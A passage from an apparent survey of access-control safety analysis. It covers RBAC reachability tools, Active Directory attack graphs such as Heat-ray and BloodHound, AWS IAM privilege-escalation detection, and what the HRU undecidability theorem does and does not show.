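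To translate an RBAC policy, Li and Tripunitara represent the whole system as one party, Sys. With slightly simplified names, the rules about Alice become:

```
Sys.FullTime    ← Sys.HumanResource.FullTime
Sys.Qualified   ← Sys.Engineer ∩ Sys.FullTime
Sys.ProjectLead ← Sys.Manager.ProjectLead ∩ Sys.Qualified
```

When Carol makes Alice full-time, she adds the statement Carol.FullTime ← Alice. Carol belongs to Sys.HumanResource, so Alice becomes a member of Sys.FullTime. To treat Carol as trusted, the analyst forbids new statements about Carol's roles.

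The language cannot express "not A", so the translation cannot handle the four-step example. Li and Tripunitara left negative preconditions and exclusions as an open problem, which Jha and colleagues later studied.

### Pruning and model checking

Jha and colleagues tested whether existing software could solve reachability problems despite their theoretical difficulty. They compared NuSMV, a model checker that searches a system's reachable states for one that breaks a given property, with XSB, a logic programming system that derives new facts from known ones.

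Before the search, their program prunes the policy in two ways. Forward pruning removes rules that can never apply. For example, if Joe holds A from the start and nobody can revoke it, the rule for C is useless. Backward pruning removes rules that cannot help reach the target. If the target is B, the program can drop the rules for C and for revoking A.

On a PC with 512 megabytes of memory, pruning cut one random policy with 100 roles from 250 rules to 20. NuSMV then took 0.94 seconds, but it had not finished after 30 minutes on the full policy. Another random policy had only 25 roles, but 57 of its 79 rules remained after pruning. NuSMV took 73 seconds on it, and XSB ran out of memory after 17 minutes. Running time depended more on the number of rules left after pruning than on the number of roles. NuSMV handled the larger searches better than XSB because it stores large sets of states in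 compressed form.

Jha and colleagues conjectured that only a small portion of a large organisation's roles would be relevant to any one question. In *RBAC-PAT*, Gofman, Luo and colleagues presented another early tool, which also checks availability, containment and information flow.

### Searching for errors with Mohawk

Jayaraman, Ganesh and Tripunitara argued that looking for errors complements verification and can work on larger policies. Their tool, Mohawk, first sets aside roles that are unlikely to matter and then restores them in stages, a method called abstraction refinement.

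If the tool starts the four-step example without A or any rule that mentions it, C seems unreachable. The tool finds the route when it restores A. Any route it finds in a reduced policy also exists in the full one, so it may find an error in a large policy while most of the roles are still missing.

Mohawk uses a bounded model checker, which searches only for routes up to a certain length. If the limit is too low, the search can miss an error, so the tool also has to estimate how long a route could be, as Jayaraman, Tripunitara and colleagues describe in *MOHAWK*. Shahen and colleagues report that the work on Mohawk included a financial company's policy with 1,363 roles and 8,885 rules, which they consider too large to analyse by hand.

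### Counting users with VAC

In *Security Analysis of Role-based Access Control through Program Verification*, Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato aim to prove policies safe even if the number of users is unlimited. Like the counting method for attributes with finitely many values, their analysis tracks only how many users have each combination of roles.

Fifty roles have 2⁵⁰ combinations, too many to count separately, so the tool VAC tracks only the combinations that appear in the rules. It writes a program with one counter for each of them, and a standard program analyser works out the range of values each counter could take. If the counter for the target role can never rise above zero, the policy is safe.

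In the four-step example, VAC would count the users who have A, those who have B but not A, and those who have C. Every user who receives B already has A, so if nobody can revoke A, the counter for "B but not A" stays at zero and no one can receive C. Counting the holders of A and B separately would not prove this.

Ferrara and colleagues tested VAC on policies for a hospital, a university and a bank. The bank policy came from Jayaraman, Ganesh and colleagues (2011), in *ARBAC Policy for a Large Multi-National Bank*, who had designed it for 18 branches. These are some of the policies that VAC proved safe:

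| Policy | Roles | Rules | Rules after pruning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hospital | 12 | 24 | 8 | 0.3 s |
| university | 32 | 132 | 43 | 0.8 s |
| bank, one branch | 34 | 593 | 593 | 51 s |
| bank, two branches | 68 | 1,186 | 1,186 | 3 min 11 s |
| bank, four branches | 136 | 2,372 | 2,372 | 13 min 27 s |

Pruning removed nothing from the bank policy, so the conjecture that few roles are relevant does not always hold. Analysing four branches took about 16 times as long as analysing one. If the time keeps growing with the square of the number of branches, analysing all 18 would take between four and five hours.

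VAC over-approximates, so it can prove that a policy is safe but not that it is unsafe. In two further tests the target was reachable, and VAC correctly found no proof of safety. But it could not show how to reach the target, so an administrator would have needed another tool to tell a real problem from a false alarm. Ferrara and colleagues describe the 2011 version of Mohawk, by contrast, as able to find errors but not to prove a policy correct.

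### Searching backwards with ASASP

ASASP, a tool from the Italian research institute FBK, works backwards from the target. It describes sets of states by logical formulas, which is why the method is called symbolic. It repeatedly works out what must have been true one step earlier, and stops when it reaches the starting state or finds no new conditions.

In the four-step example, a user must have B and lack A to receive C. An administrator can arrange this by revoking A from someone who has both. That user must have had A before receiving B, and anyone may receive A, so the search reaches the starting state. If nobody can revoke A, the only way for a user to have B but not A would be to receive B without having A. The rules forbid this, so the search ends and C is unreachable.

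The formulas do not specify the number of users, so a proof of safety holds for any finite number. ASASP can also handle rules that depend on time or on attributes such as those in a user's profile. FBK describes ASASP as competitive in speed with Mohawk and VAC.

### Rules with time limits

Shahen and colleagues built Cree, a safety analysis tool for policies in which roles and administrative powers apply only at certain times. In one of their examples, Bob is a surgeon and also has the physician role from 8 am to 5 pm. Between 8 and 9 am, a hospital director may make a surgeon a consulting physician for the period from 8 am to noon, but only if the surgeon is not a physician during those hours. The director may also revoke the physician role for the same period.

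Bob can therefore become a consulting physician in the morning if the director first revokes Bob's role as physician, just as Joe had to lose A before he could get C. Bob cannot become one from 1 to 5 pm because no rule assigns the role for those hours.

The problem remains PSPACE-complete when time limits are added. The tool Cree first checks whether a polynomial-time method is enough. If not, it prunes the policy and passes it to the model checker NuSMV, using abstraction refinement and an estimate of the longest path needed. Shahen and colleagues compared Cree with five earlier tools and found it faster on some classes of policy and no slower on the rest.

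## Attack graphs of enterprise directories

The tools for role policies work from rules about what administrators may do next, but an attacker in a large Windows network may not need an administrator's help, because control of one account or computer often brings control of another. Security teams therefore draw the network as an attack graph, which shows who could take control of what. This analysis is now standard practice in large companies, according to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026).

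### From directory to graph

Microsoft's Active Directory is the central register of users, groups and computers in most large Windows networks. It also records who may change each entry, for example by resetting a user's password or adding members to a group. Other programs find out who administers each computer and who is logged in to it.

An attack graph combines these facts. An arrow from x to y means that whoever controls x can gain control of y, or of the rights that y carries:

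| Arrow | Recorded fact | Why it gives control |
|---|---|---|
| account → group | the account is a member | members have the group's rights |
| account or group → computer | it administers the computer | an administrator can change anything there |
| computer → account | the account has a session there | the computer can act for a logged-in user |
| account → account | the first may reset the second's password | whoever sets a password can use the account |
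| account → group | the account may add members | it can add itself |

Suppose Joe works on a helpdesk whose staff look after the office computers, and Ann, a senior administrator, has logged in to one of them:

```
Joe --member of--> Helpdesk --administers--> PC7 --has session of--> Ann --member of--> Domain Admins
```

Domain Admins is the group with full control of the directory. Joe, or anyone who steals his account, can reach it in four steps, even though there may be a good reason for each of the four facts that make this possible.

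Microsoft's recommended design rules out such paths by dividing the network into tiers, with the most powerful accounts and servers in Tier 0. Nothing in a lower tier may control anything in a higher one, and administrators from a higher tier may not log in to computers in a lower one, which is the rule Ann broke. If everyone follows both rules, no arrow leads upwards, so no path does either. Ngo describes how networks gradually depart from this design through hurried changes, forgotten permissions and people with several jobs. He cites a survey in which about 70% of users had at least one path to Tier 0.

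### Control compared with take and grant

A control arrow works much like a take right, because an attacker can follow a chain of control arrows just as a take-grant subject follows a chain of take arrows.

Grant rights have no direct counterpart in an attack graph. The right to add members to a group resembles a grant right, since it lets an account give the group's rights to others, but it appears in the graph as control because the account can also add itself. The graph leaves out rights that could be granted only by people the attacker does not control. For example, Ann could make Joe a domain administrator at any time, which can-share includes but an attack graph does not.

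Arrows in an attack graph also work in only one direction, whereas two cooperating take-grant subjects can pass rights against an arrow. *OpenGraph Graph Theory*, a guide from SpecterOps, which makes the attack-graph tool BloodHound, explains that membership arrows run from user to group because members gain the group's privileges without giving the group control over them.

The analysis treats every arrow as always usable, so an attacker never loses control of anything and no step can block a later one. So the order of steps doesn't matter, unlike in the role policy, where Joe had to gain role A and then lose it. An ordinary search that follows the arrows forward from Joe finds everything he could control, in time proportional to the number of points and arrows. A shortest-path search finds the route with the fewest steps.

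### Heat-ray

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, measured how far control could spread in a real organisation through what they called identity snowball attacks. In such an attack, an attacker who controls one computer uses the identities of the people logged in there to gain control of more computers, where other people are logged in, and so on.

Dunagan and colleagues' data covered eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 351,919 points: 197,631 computers, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups. Of its 4.5 million arrows, about 3.7 million were group memberships and only 130,796 were logins. They picked 1,000 computers at random from those with at least one login. From 981 of them, an attacker could reach more than 1,000 other computers.

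This result assumes the worst case, that people keep logging in to the same computers. If each login instead ended at once and never happened again, an attacker could still reach more than 700 other computers within a day from the median starting computer.

The Heat-ray system suggests which arrows to remove by looking for a sparse cut, a small set of arrows whose removal splits the graph into two large parts. Finding the best cut is NP-hard, so Heat-ray estimates each arrow's importance by computing shortest paths around a sample of points and counting how many of them use that arrow. This takes just under a minute.

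Somebody may need an important arrow for their job, so an administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion. A machine-learning program uses these decisions to estimate how disruptive it would be to remove each of the other arrows. The program bases its estimates on 12 simple counts, such as how many accounts lead to the arrow's starting point. Heat-ray then makes new suggestions.

Dunagan and colleagues compared ten rounds with simpler rules that could make a similar number of suggestions:

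| Changes | Starting computers, out of 1,000, that can reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| none | 981 |
| Heat-ray, one round | 453 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |
| take administrator rights from groups with many members and many computers | over 503 |
| let powerful accounts log in to only one computer each | over 776 |
| both simple rules together | over 240 |

The first round had such a large effect because some computers gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members. The first two rounds also revealed a few automated scripts that used powerful accounts to log in to many computers. The simple rules did worse because they depend only on an arrow's immediate surroundings.

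Over the ten rounds, Heat-ray made 9,000 suggestions, and the researchers themselves judged 1,745 of them acceptable, using guidelines based on their work with the organisation's administrators. The process took less than three hours. The 96% reduction, from 981 to 41, is therefore predicted from an edited graph, not measured on the network after the changes.

### BloodHound

BloodHound made this kind of graph widely available. It finds a shortest path from a given starting point to Domain Admins. SpecterOps, which makes BloodHound, says in *bloodhound-docs* that attackers use it to find such paths and defenders use it to remove them.

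The commercial edition also ranks arrows as "choke points". The company has not published the full method, but Ngo describes the version in its patent. If an arrow from x to y leads on to Tier 0, its score is the number of points that can reach x. If the helpdesk has 200 members, the arrow from Helpdesk to PC7 scores at least 200. However, the method scores each arrow separately. If the helpdesk has a second route to Tier 0, the arrows on both routes score highly, but removing just one of them leaves the other route open.

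BloodHound also covers Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, because attack paths can cross from one directory to another. SpecterOps (2025) describes an attack in which the group Storm-0501 gained Domain Admin privileges in a company's own network, then moved into Entra ID through weaknesses in the accounts that synchronise the two. SpecterOps sells a product against such attacks, so its account is not neutral, but the case shows why a graph of only one directory may miss part of an attack path.

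BloodHound 8.0 added OpenGraph, which lets users add points and arrows from other systems. Help Net Security's *BloodHound 8.0 debuts with major upgrades in attack path management* gives GitHub, Snowflake and Microsoft SQL Server as examples. SpecterOps (2026) then announced its own extensions for Okta, an identity provider, and for GitHub and Mac computers.

According to SpecterOps, the path search uses a new kind of arrow only if an extension declares it "traversable", meaning that an attacker could follow it. Someone must therefore decide what each permission in the new system lets its holder control, and a wrong decision can hide a path.

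### Choosing which arrows to cut

Finding a path is easy, but choosing the best few arrows to remove is hard. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, give an example much like this one:

```
Ann --+                +--> Server1 --+
      |                |              |
Bob --+--> Computer ---+              +--> Domain Admins
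      |                |              |
Joe --+                +--> Server2 --+
```

A defender can remove two arrows, but neither of the last two, which the organisation needs. A greedy method, which removes the arrow that helps most at each step, cuts off two of the three people and leaves the third with a path. Removing both arrows from the computer to the servers would cut off all three, but the greedy method doesn't choose them because removing either one alone cuts off nobody.

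Earlier work had shown that the problem is NP-hard, even with a single starting point. Guo and colleagues proved that it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of arrows to remove, even if all attack paths are short. Directories typically do have short attack paths, but their most helpful feature is that their graphs resemble trees. They tend to follow the organisation chart, with a branch for each department and a few extra arrows for exceptions, such as an account in human resources that needs marketing data. On an exact tree, the greedy method is optimal.

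The algorithms were tested on a simulated directory with 5,997 points, of which only 339 could reach Domain Admins. With ten arrows to remove and five possible starting points, an optimal algorithm took 5.5 seconds and reduced the attacker's average chance of success to 0.31. The greedy method took 0.1 seconds and left it at 0.48.

Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, gave each arrow its own probability of failure. Taking negative logarithms of the success probabilities turns the most probable path into a shortest path, as it would in Frank and Bishop's take-grant graphs. Most points have only one outgoing arrow. Cutting a chain of such points once is enough, so the faster of the paper's two optimal methods replaces each chain with a single arrow and solves the smaller problem with a standard solver.

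This method took 0.06 seconds for five removals on a simulated graph with 12,001 points and 45,780 arrows. Their other method, which uses a more general measure of how tree-like a graph is, took more than four hours.

Zhang, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Double Oracle Algorithm for Hardening Large Active Directory Systems*, avoid considering every arrow:

1. Find the attacker's best path and put it on a list.
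2. Find a set of arrows, within the limit on removals, that cuts every path on the list.
3. Find the attacker's best path in what remains, add it to the list and repeat.

The algorithm stops when no path remains or when blocking the listed paths would take more removals than allowed. It drops a listed path if it later finds one that is better for the attacker. It took seconds on simulated graphs with almost 100,000 points, where the fastest earlier method took over an hour. It was also fast on a real university directory with 55,949 points and 625,835 arrows, but that test used incomplete data and allowed only five removals. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of removals, and in some tests it reached the one-hour time limit.

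Zhang and colleagues also tested the ranking used by GoodHound, an open-source tool that flags the arrows that appear in the largest number of shortest paths. Defenders who followed that ranking would sometimes have to remove thousands of arrows to eliminate the attacker's best paths, when removing fewer than 20 was enough. One reason is that the path with the fewest steps is not always the one most likely to succeed.

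These algorithms take as input a list of the arrows an organisation can do without. In *Adaptive Wizard for Removing Cross-Tier Misconfigurations in Active Directory*, Ngo, Guo and Nguyen instead show an administrator one complete path at a time and ask which of its arrows to remove. With enough rounds, this removes every path, provided each has an arrow the organisation can give up. Asking about single arrows may leave some paths in place, because a cautious administrator can refuse too many removals. For paths with no arrow the organisation can give up, Ngo's thesis proposes placing decoys to detect an attacker early.

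Minimising the expected number of questions is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem. Ngo and colleagues therefore use faster approximate methods for larger graphs.

### What the graph leaves out

Old session data can cause both false alarms and missed paths. Suppose Ann was logged in to PC7 only on Monday and Joe joined the helpdesk on Tuesday. A graph that ignores time shows a path from Joe to Ann, which is a false alarm unless she logs in there again. If the scan runs while she is away, it misses a path that will open when she returns. In his work on decoys, Ngo puts times on the arrows and counts a path only if its steps can happen in that order.

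A computer that an attacker controls may also send false data about who administers it. Dunagan and colleagues argue that this does little harm to their method, because the false data concern only who could gain control of a computer the attacker already has. The arrows leading out of that computer come from logins, which a central server records.

The graph can understate the risk of attack because it has no arrow for an unknown software flaw that lets someone take over a server without any recorded permission. The absence of a path therefore shows only that the recorded kinds of control do not connect two points. Heat-ray's graph also left out known flaws that let an ordinary user of a computer become its administrator. A graph can also overstate the risk, because a firewall may stop an attacker from using one of its arrows.

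Rights that depend on several conditions can cause false alarms or missed paths. On some computers that run Citrix remote-access software, an ordinary account can connect remotely only if it has permission to do so and belongs to a local group. An arrow based on the permission alone may be a false alarm, so SpecterOps provides a setting that checks for both. But a check of current memberships can miss a path on which Joe first gains control of an account that can add him to the group.

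The same difficulty arises when one person must approve another's request. The attacker then needs both accounts, and a single path cannot represent that. Drawing an arrow from each account implies that either one is enough, which produces false alarms, while omitting both arrows misses the attack. A search could count a point as reached only once the attacker controls everything it requires. The search would still take linear time, because the set of points is fixed and the attacker never loses control of one, but finding the attack with the fewest steps would become NP-hard.

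## Reachability analysis of cloud identity policies

A directory records most control rights one by one, so an attack graph can copy them as arrows. On a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), an analyst has to work out each right by combining several policies. Some tools do this to show who has access now. Others look for access that someone could gain by acting as another identity, editing policies or creating new identities.

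### How AWS decides a request

Each request to AWS has a principal (the user or role that makes it), an action, such as reading a file, and a resource. An AWS role is not a job title, as it was in role-based access control. It is an identity with its own permissions, which others can temporarily act as. A policy is a list of statements that allow or deny certain actions on certain resources, sometimes only under conditions such as a particular network address. The main types are:

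| Policy | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| identity policy | a user, group or role | gives that identity permissions |
| resource policy | a resource, such as a storage bucket | gives named principals access to it |
| trust policy | a role | determines who may act as the role |
| permissions boundary | a user or role | caps what identity policies can give it |
| organisation policy | whole accounts | caps what the accounts' principals can do, or what anyone can do to their resources |

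According to AWS (2025), the platform refuses every request that no policy allows, except those of an account's root user, and one applicable deny overrides any number of allows. For an ordinary user and a resource in the same account, the rule is roughly:

```
allowed = no policy denies the request
          and the organisation policies allow it
          and ( the resource policy allows it
                or ( an identity policy allows it
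                     and the boundary, if there is one, allows it ) )
```

A boundary does not limit everything a user can do. Suppose Joe's identity policy lets him read and write in a bucket called Data, but his boundary allows only reading. He can then only read. But if Data's own policy names Joe and lets him write, he can write despite the boundary.

Requests from one account to another need permission from both sides. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give the example of a role, Ace, in account 111 that wants to read a bucket, Photo, in account 222:

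| Photo's policy allows account 111 | Ace's identity policy allows reading Photo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | denied |
| no | yes | denied |
| yes | yes | allowed |

The bucket's owner trusts account 111, whose administrators decide which of their users and roles get the access, so the owner does not need to know that Ace exists.

A principal can use a role in two ways. It can assume the role, which means obtaining temporary credentials to act as it, if the role's trust policy permits this. It can also pass the role to a service, for example by starting a virtual machine that will act as the role. To do this, the principal needs permission to pass that role, and the role's trust policy must allow the service to assume it.

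### Current access as a logical formula

Trying every possible request against a policy would never end, because policies contain wildcards that match any name. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) introduced Zelkova, a tool that turns a policy into a logical formula. The formula has variables for the principal, action and resource, and is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows. An SMT solver then searches for values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

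One of their examples concerns a folder of course files. Policy X lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read the whole folder, but denies students the answers. With p for the principal and r for the resource, the formulas are:

```
X = (p is students and r is Exam)
    or (p is assistants and (r is Exam or r is Answers))

Y = (r is in the folder)
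    and not (p is students and r is Answers)
```

To check whether Y allows everything that X allows, the solver looks for a request that X allows but Y does not. There is none, so X is no more permissive than Y. The reverse check finds a request that only Y allows, such as a stranger reading the class roster, because Y protects the answers from students but opens everything else to the public.

This comparison also lets users state their security requirements as policies. A user writes a policy that allows the most access anyone should have, and Zelkova checks whether the real policy allows anything more.

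Wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete even though the policies never change, because the difficulty comes from matching text patterns. Backes and colleagues report that, in practice, Zelkova answered 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds.

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, and its separate results cannot simply be combined. In the last row of the table about Ace, the bucket's policy allows account 111 but does not mention Ace. Zelkova would report that this policy alone does not allow Ace's request, although AWS allows it. Barnett and colleagues therefore built a second tool that evaluates the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for his account, and then applies the rules for combining policies.

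The researchers tested their model against the real authorisation engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the two always agreed. The tests focused on how policies combine, because Zelkova's treatment of single policies had already been in use for years. They also revealed two unusual cases missing from AWS's public documentation. On a million real questions, the median response time was 182 milliseconds.

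Customers can use this kind of analysis through IAM Access Analyzer (IAM stands for identity and access management). In 2026, AWS lists these functions:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| external access | finds resources that policies share with outsiders |
| internal access | finds which of an organisation's own users and roles can reach selected resources |
| unused access | finds roles, passwords, keys and permissions that nobody has used for a chosen time |
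| policy checks | finds errors, new access that an edited policy would give, and forbidden actions |
| policy generation | drafts a policy from the actions recorded in activity logs |

The analyser reports external access by sending Zelkova increasingly specific queries. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the underlying method, which condenses a complicated policy into a few statements of who has access. Patel and Ivanou report in *AWS Partners enhance cloud security with new IAM Access Analyzer* that AWS launched the newer internal-access function on 17 June 2025 for three storage and database services.

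AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that when the analyser can't determine whether a statement grants access to an outsider, it reports that the statement does. It also reports access for an outside account even if nobody in that account could currently use it. External findings therefore lean towards false alarms to avoid missing real access. Internal findings are not available to organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

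### A chain through three principals

These findings describe access under the policies in force at the time. Suppose an account has three principals:

| Principal | What it may do | Who may act as it |
|---|---|---|
| Joe, a developer | assume Builder | Joe |
| Builder, a role for test builds | start virtual machines and pass them any role | Joe's team |
| Admin, a role for nightly maintenance | anything | virtual machines |

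Each policy looks harmless. Joe can only run builds. Builder cannot read data or edit policies, and no person can assume Admin. But Joe can reach Admin in two steps:

1. Joe assumes Builder.
2. As Builder, he starts a virtual machine and passes Admin to it. The machine carries out his instructions with Admin's permissions.

Joe has not edited any policy, and AWS has correctly allowed every request. Before the first step, a solver would also have correctly concluded that Joe is not allowed to access the payroll files. A policy denying Joe access to those files would not help, because the later requests come from Admin. The organisation can break the chain by letting Builder pass only a weak role intended for builds.

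### From permissions to arrows

Security specialists call such a chain privilege escalation. PMapper, an open-source tool, looks for it by drawing a graph of an account's users and roles. As Palo Alto Networks' *IAM-Deescalate helps mitigate privilege escalation risk in AWS identity and access management* explains, an arrow from A to B means that A can act as B, either by assuming the role or by passing it to a machine that A controls. A principal is risky if it is not an administrator but has a path to one:

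```
Joe --assumes--> Builder --passes to its own machine--> Admin
```

Searching the graph is as easy as searching a directory graph, but deciding which arrows to draw is hard. The second arrow here requires that Builder may start machines and pass Admin in particular, and that Admin's trust policy accepts machines. These permissions may come from different policies, and a deny in another policy may cancel one of them.

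An arrow can also depend on what else is in the account. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) considers a principal that may change the code of any cloud function, a small program that runs on demand. This permission gives the principal no further access if there are no functions, if none of them has a role, or if nothing ever runs them. A principal that may also run functions doesn't need anything else to run them.

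The two permissions may belong to different roles that Joe can assume. He can then change the code as one role and run it as the other. A tool that draws an arrow only when a single principal has both permissions will miss this path.

Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, set out to cover all the ways permissions spread on AWS. They reviewed more than 14,000 operations and found five ways: attaching permissions directly, getting a service to attach them, joining a group or assuming a role, running code as another identity, and creating or resetting another identity's credentials. From these they wrote 219 templates, each listing the operations that can carry permissions from one type of entity to another.

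Their detector first works out which permissions everyone holds through existing groups and roles. It then uses the attacker's permissions to open new connections and passes permissions along them, repeating this until the attacker has the target permission or nothing changes. Permissions only accumulate, so the method runs in polynomial time. It took at most 40 seconds on a real configuration with 251 entities and 2,826 permissions.

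### Misses and false alarms

How much do such tools miss? Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* tested four open-source tools on 31 known escalation paths in September 2021. In the 2026 version of their work, Hu and Khurshid compared three of the same tools with their own on those 31 cases, on 500 synthetic ones and on two real company configurations:

| Tool | Found, of 31 known paths | Missed, of 500 synthetic cases | Found, of 2 real cases |
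|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 22 | 12% | 0 |
| Pacu | 21 | 20% | 0 |
| Cloudsplaining | 19 | 26% | 0 |
| TAC | 31 | 0% | 2 |

AWSPX, the fourth tool Bishop Fox tested, found 14. Pacu and Cloudsplaining look for fixed combinations of permissions and don't follow chains, but both real cases needed at least five steps.

TAC's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. A language model generated the synthetic cases from much the same documentation and earlier studies that Hu and Khurshid used for their templates, so an unknown type of escalation would probably be missing from both the cases and the templates. The real cases are a more independent test, but there are only two. Hu and Khurshid also state that PMapper entirely misses escalation through running code or taking over credentials, although Bishop Fox had recorded PMapper detecting examples of both.

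New services keep adding paths. In December 2025, Datadog Security Labs published a catalogue of 65 paths, including 27 that none of the open-source tools it evaluated detected.

There is less evidence about false alarms. Hu and Khurshid state that none of the tools they compared raises any, but each of their test cases contains a real escalation, so the tests could not have shown otherwise. Bishop Fox found several causes of false alarms. AWSPX ignored denies, only PMapper accounted for organisation policies, and none of the four tools automatically evaluated conditions. A permission whose conditions restrict it to the head office's network would therefore look usable from anywhere. An outside tool may be unable to settle such cases because it has no information about where a request will come from.

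Excess permissions are common. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions granted to serverless applications, which run on demand without a dedicated server, with the permissions they need. It found that 18.8% had unneeded permissions for privilege escalation. An attacker could not necessarily exploit all of these applications, because the other requirements for an escalation path may be missing.

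Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, tracked the permissions of software identities over time in a large organisation on Microsoft Azure. Some identities moved repeatedly through the same set of permission states, and Parisel found persistent escalation patterns that analysing any single moment would not reveal.

Hu and Khurshid built a version of TAC for companies that are unwilling to give an outside auditor their full configuration. It asks the customer whether a certain entity has a certain permission, and the customer can refuse to answer. With up to 100 questions per case, it missed 27% of the synthetic escalations but found both real ones within 60 questions.

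### Searching through policy changes

An attacker who can edit policies changes the rules during the attack. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, describe an administrator role for one department. It may create and edit any role whose name begins with "dept2/", except itself. A storage bucket in the same account holds classified files, and its policy admits only roles whose names begin with "dept1/". Someone who steals the administrator role's credentials can still read the files:

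1. Create a new role, dept2/Helper.
2. Give it full permissions over storage.
3. Assume it.
4. Delete the bucket's policy.
5. Read the files.

The deny that stops the administrator role from editing itself achieves nothing, because the role can create another that is stronger than itself.

Shevrin and Margalit translate the account into a finite model and use a model checker to search for such sequences. The model records whether each policy is original, deleted, or updated, but not the text of an edited policy. They assume that an updated policy allows whatever the attacker wants. They also assume that a condition the tool does not recognise never stops the attacker, which can cause false alarms.

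Another possible cause is that their formula lets a resource policy bypass a role's permissions boundary. According to AWS's 2025 documentation, the boundary generally still applies when a resource policy names the role.

A security team at a large financial institution tried the tool on about 100 accounts that were not yet in live use. The team asked it 141 questions about whether anyone could gain certain access to stored files or message queues. The tool found at least one way for 99 of them and none within ten steps for the other 42. About 60% of the results had only one step, and some of those were legitimate access. Shevrin and Margalit judged all the results correct and estimated that about half called for a fix.

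One of the errors came from a policy that someone had apparently copied from another account without changing all the account numbers. Its deny statement still referred to a role in the old account, so it did not restrict the role of the same name in the new one.

On an ordinary laptop, the tool took less than 40 seconds to find planted attacks of up to five steps in single accounts with as many as 700 identities and policies. Finding a two-step attack across 80 accounts took about six and a half minutes. Shevrin and Margalit acknowledge that the model omits many AWS actions and that finding no attack within ten steps does not prove safety.

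### The ingredients of the general HRU model

Permission to edit policies and create principals reintroduces the features that make safety undecidable in the HRU model. Creating a role adds a subject to the access matrix, and editing a policy adds or deletes rights. Passing a role requires several conditions to hold at once. A trust policy can name one particular role, so new roles could form a chain like the one that represents a Turing machine's tape in the HRU proof.

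Unlimited creation does not prove that safety is undecidable on AWS, because the take-grant model also allows it and safety is easy to decide there. If an attacker can write any policy for a role and then assume the role, a single policy that allows everything gives at least as much access as any longer sequence of steps. Safety is harder to decide when names, conditions and boundaries restrict what the attacker may write.

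Cloud policies are harder to analyze than HRU commands in one respect, because deleting a deny can open access, as it did in step 4 of the attack on the classified files. A method that only accumulates permissions can therefore miss an attack, as it could with role policies.

Shevrin and Margalit keep their model finite by allowing only a fixed number of new roles and other resources. One new role for each relevant combination of account and name pattern would probably be enough if the attacker can always give that role the most permissive policy, but they do not prove this.

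### Limits on granting permissions

Platforms can make the analysis easier by limiting what administrators may grant. Barnett and colleagues write that an AWS principal can delegate only access that it has. This describes how access passes from an account to its users and roles, but an administrator can still write a policy that gives a new role more access than the administrator has, as the department's administrator role did.

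An organisation can prevent that by letting Ann create roles only if she attaches a particular permissions boundary to each one. No policy she writes for a role can then give it permissions outside the boundary. She must not be able to remove or edit the boundary. The boundary must also exclude permission to assume or pass stronger roles, because anyone who acts as Admin has Admin's limits instead of their own.

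Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many computers, has a general rule against escalation. A Kubernetes role is a list of permissions that applies either in one section, called a namespace, or everywhere. Users who may edit roles can include only permissions they already hold over at least the same area. The same test applies when a user assigns a role. Two special permissions, "escalate" and "bind", exempt trusted administrators from these checks.

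Suppose Ann can edit and assign roles in the namespace Shop and can read its settings but not its passwords. She can let Joe read the settings, but she cannot create a role that reads passwords, for him or herself. This is a form of attenuation. If nobody in a group has the two exemptions, editing and assigning roles lets its members share their permissions but never gives them one that none of them had.

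The rule does not cover other ways of acting as somebody else. Programs in Kubernetes run under service accounts, and anyone who may start programs in a namespace can normally choose any service account there and use its permissions. This resembles Joe's second step, except that passing the identity requires no separate permission. A reachability graph of Kubernetes therefore needs an arrow from everyone who can start programs in a namespace to every service account in it.

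## What the undecidability result does and does not show

Cloud platforms have most of the features that make safety undecidable in the HRU model, yet security teams analyse them routinely. Some people have nevertheless cited the 1976 theorem to argue that nobody can verify that a system is secure, and others have dismissed it as irrelevant to real computers. The discussion had begun by 1977, when Anita Jones, one of the inventors of the take-grant model, presented a paper on the usefulness of protection models at a workshop in Atlanta. Another paper at the workshop offered a perspective on the decidability results.

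### "Secure systems cannot be verified"

This argument combines the theorem that no algorithm decides safety for every protection system with the mistaken assumption that verifying one system requires such an algorithm. Verifying a system requires only a proof for that system, like the short proof that Joe can never own Data.

Harrison and colleagues made the same point by comparing protection systems with the grammars of programming languages. A grammar is a set of rules for building valid expressions, and it is ambiguous if the rules give some expression two different structures. Here is a small example:

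```
expression → number
expression → expression − expression
```

Under these rules, 7 − 4 − 2 can mean (7 − 4) − 2, which is 1, or 7 − (4 − 2), which is 5. No algorithm can determine, for every grammar of this general kind, whether it is ambiguous. Language designers can still write unambiguous grammars. For example, if the second rule becomes "expression → expression − number", the same expressions are valid but only the first reading remains.

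For any fixed k, designers can also use an algorithm to check whether a grammar is LR(k), which means that a program reading from left to right can always determine which rule applies by looking at most k symbols ahead. A grammar that passes is unambiguous, though a grammar that fails is not necessarily ambiguous. Most programming languages have grammars that pass, so the undecidability of ambiguity in general seldom causes trouble.

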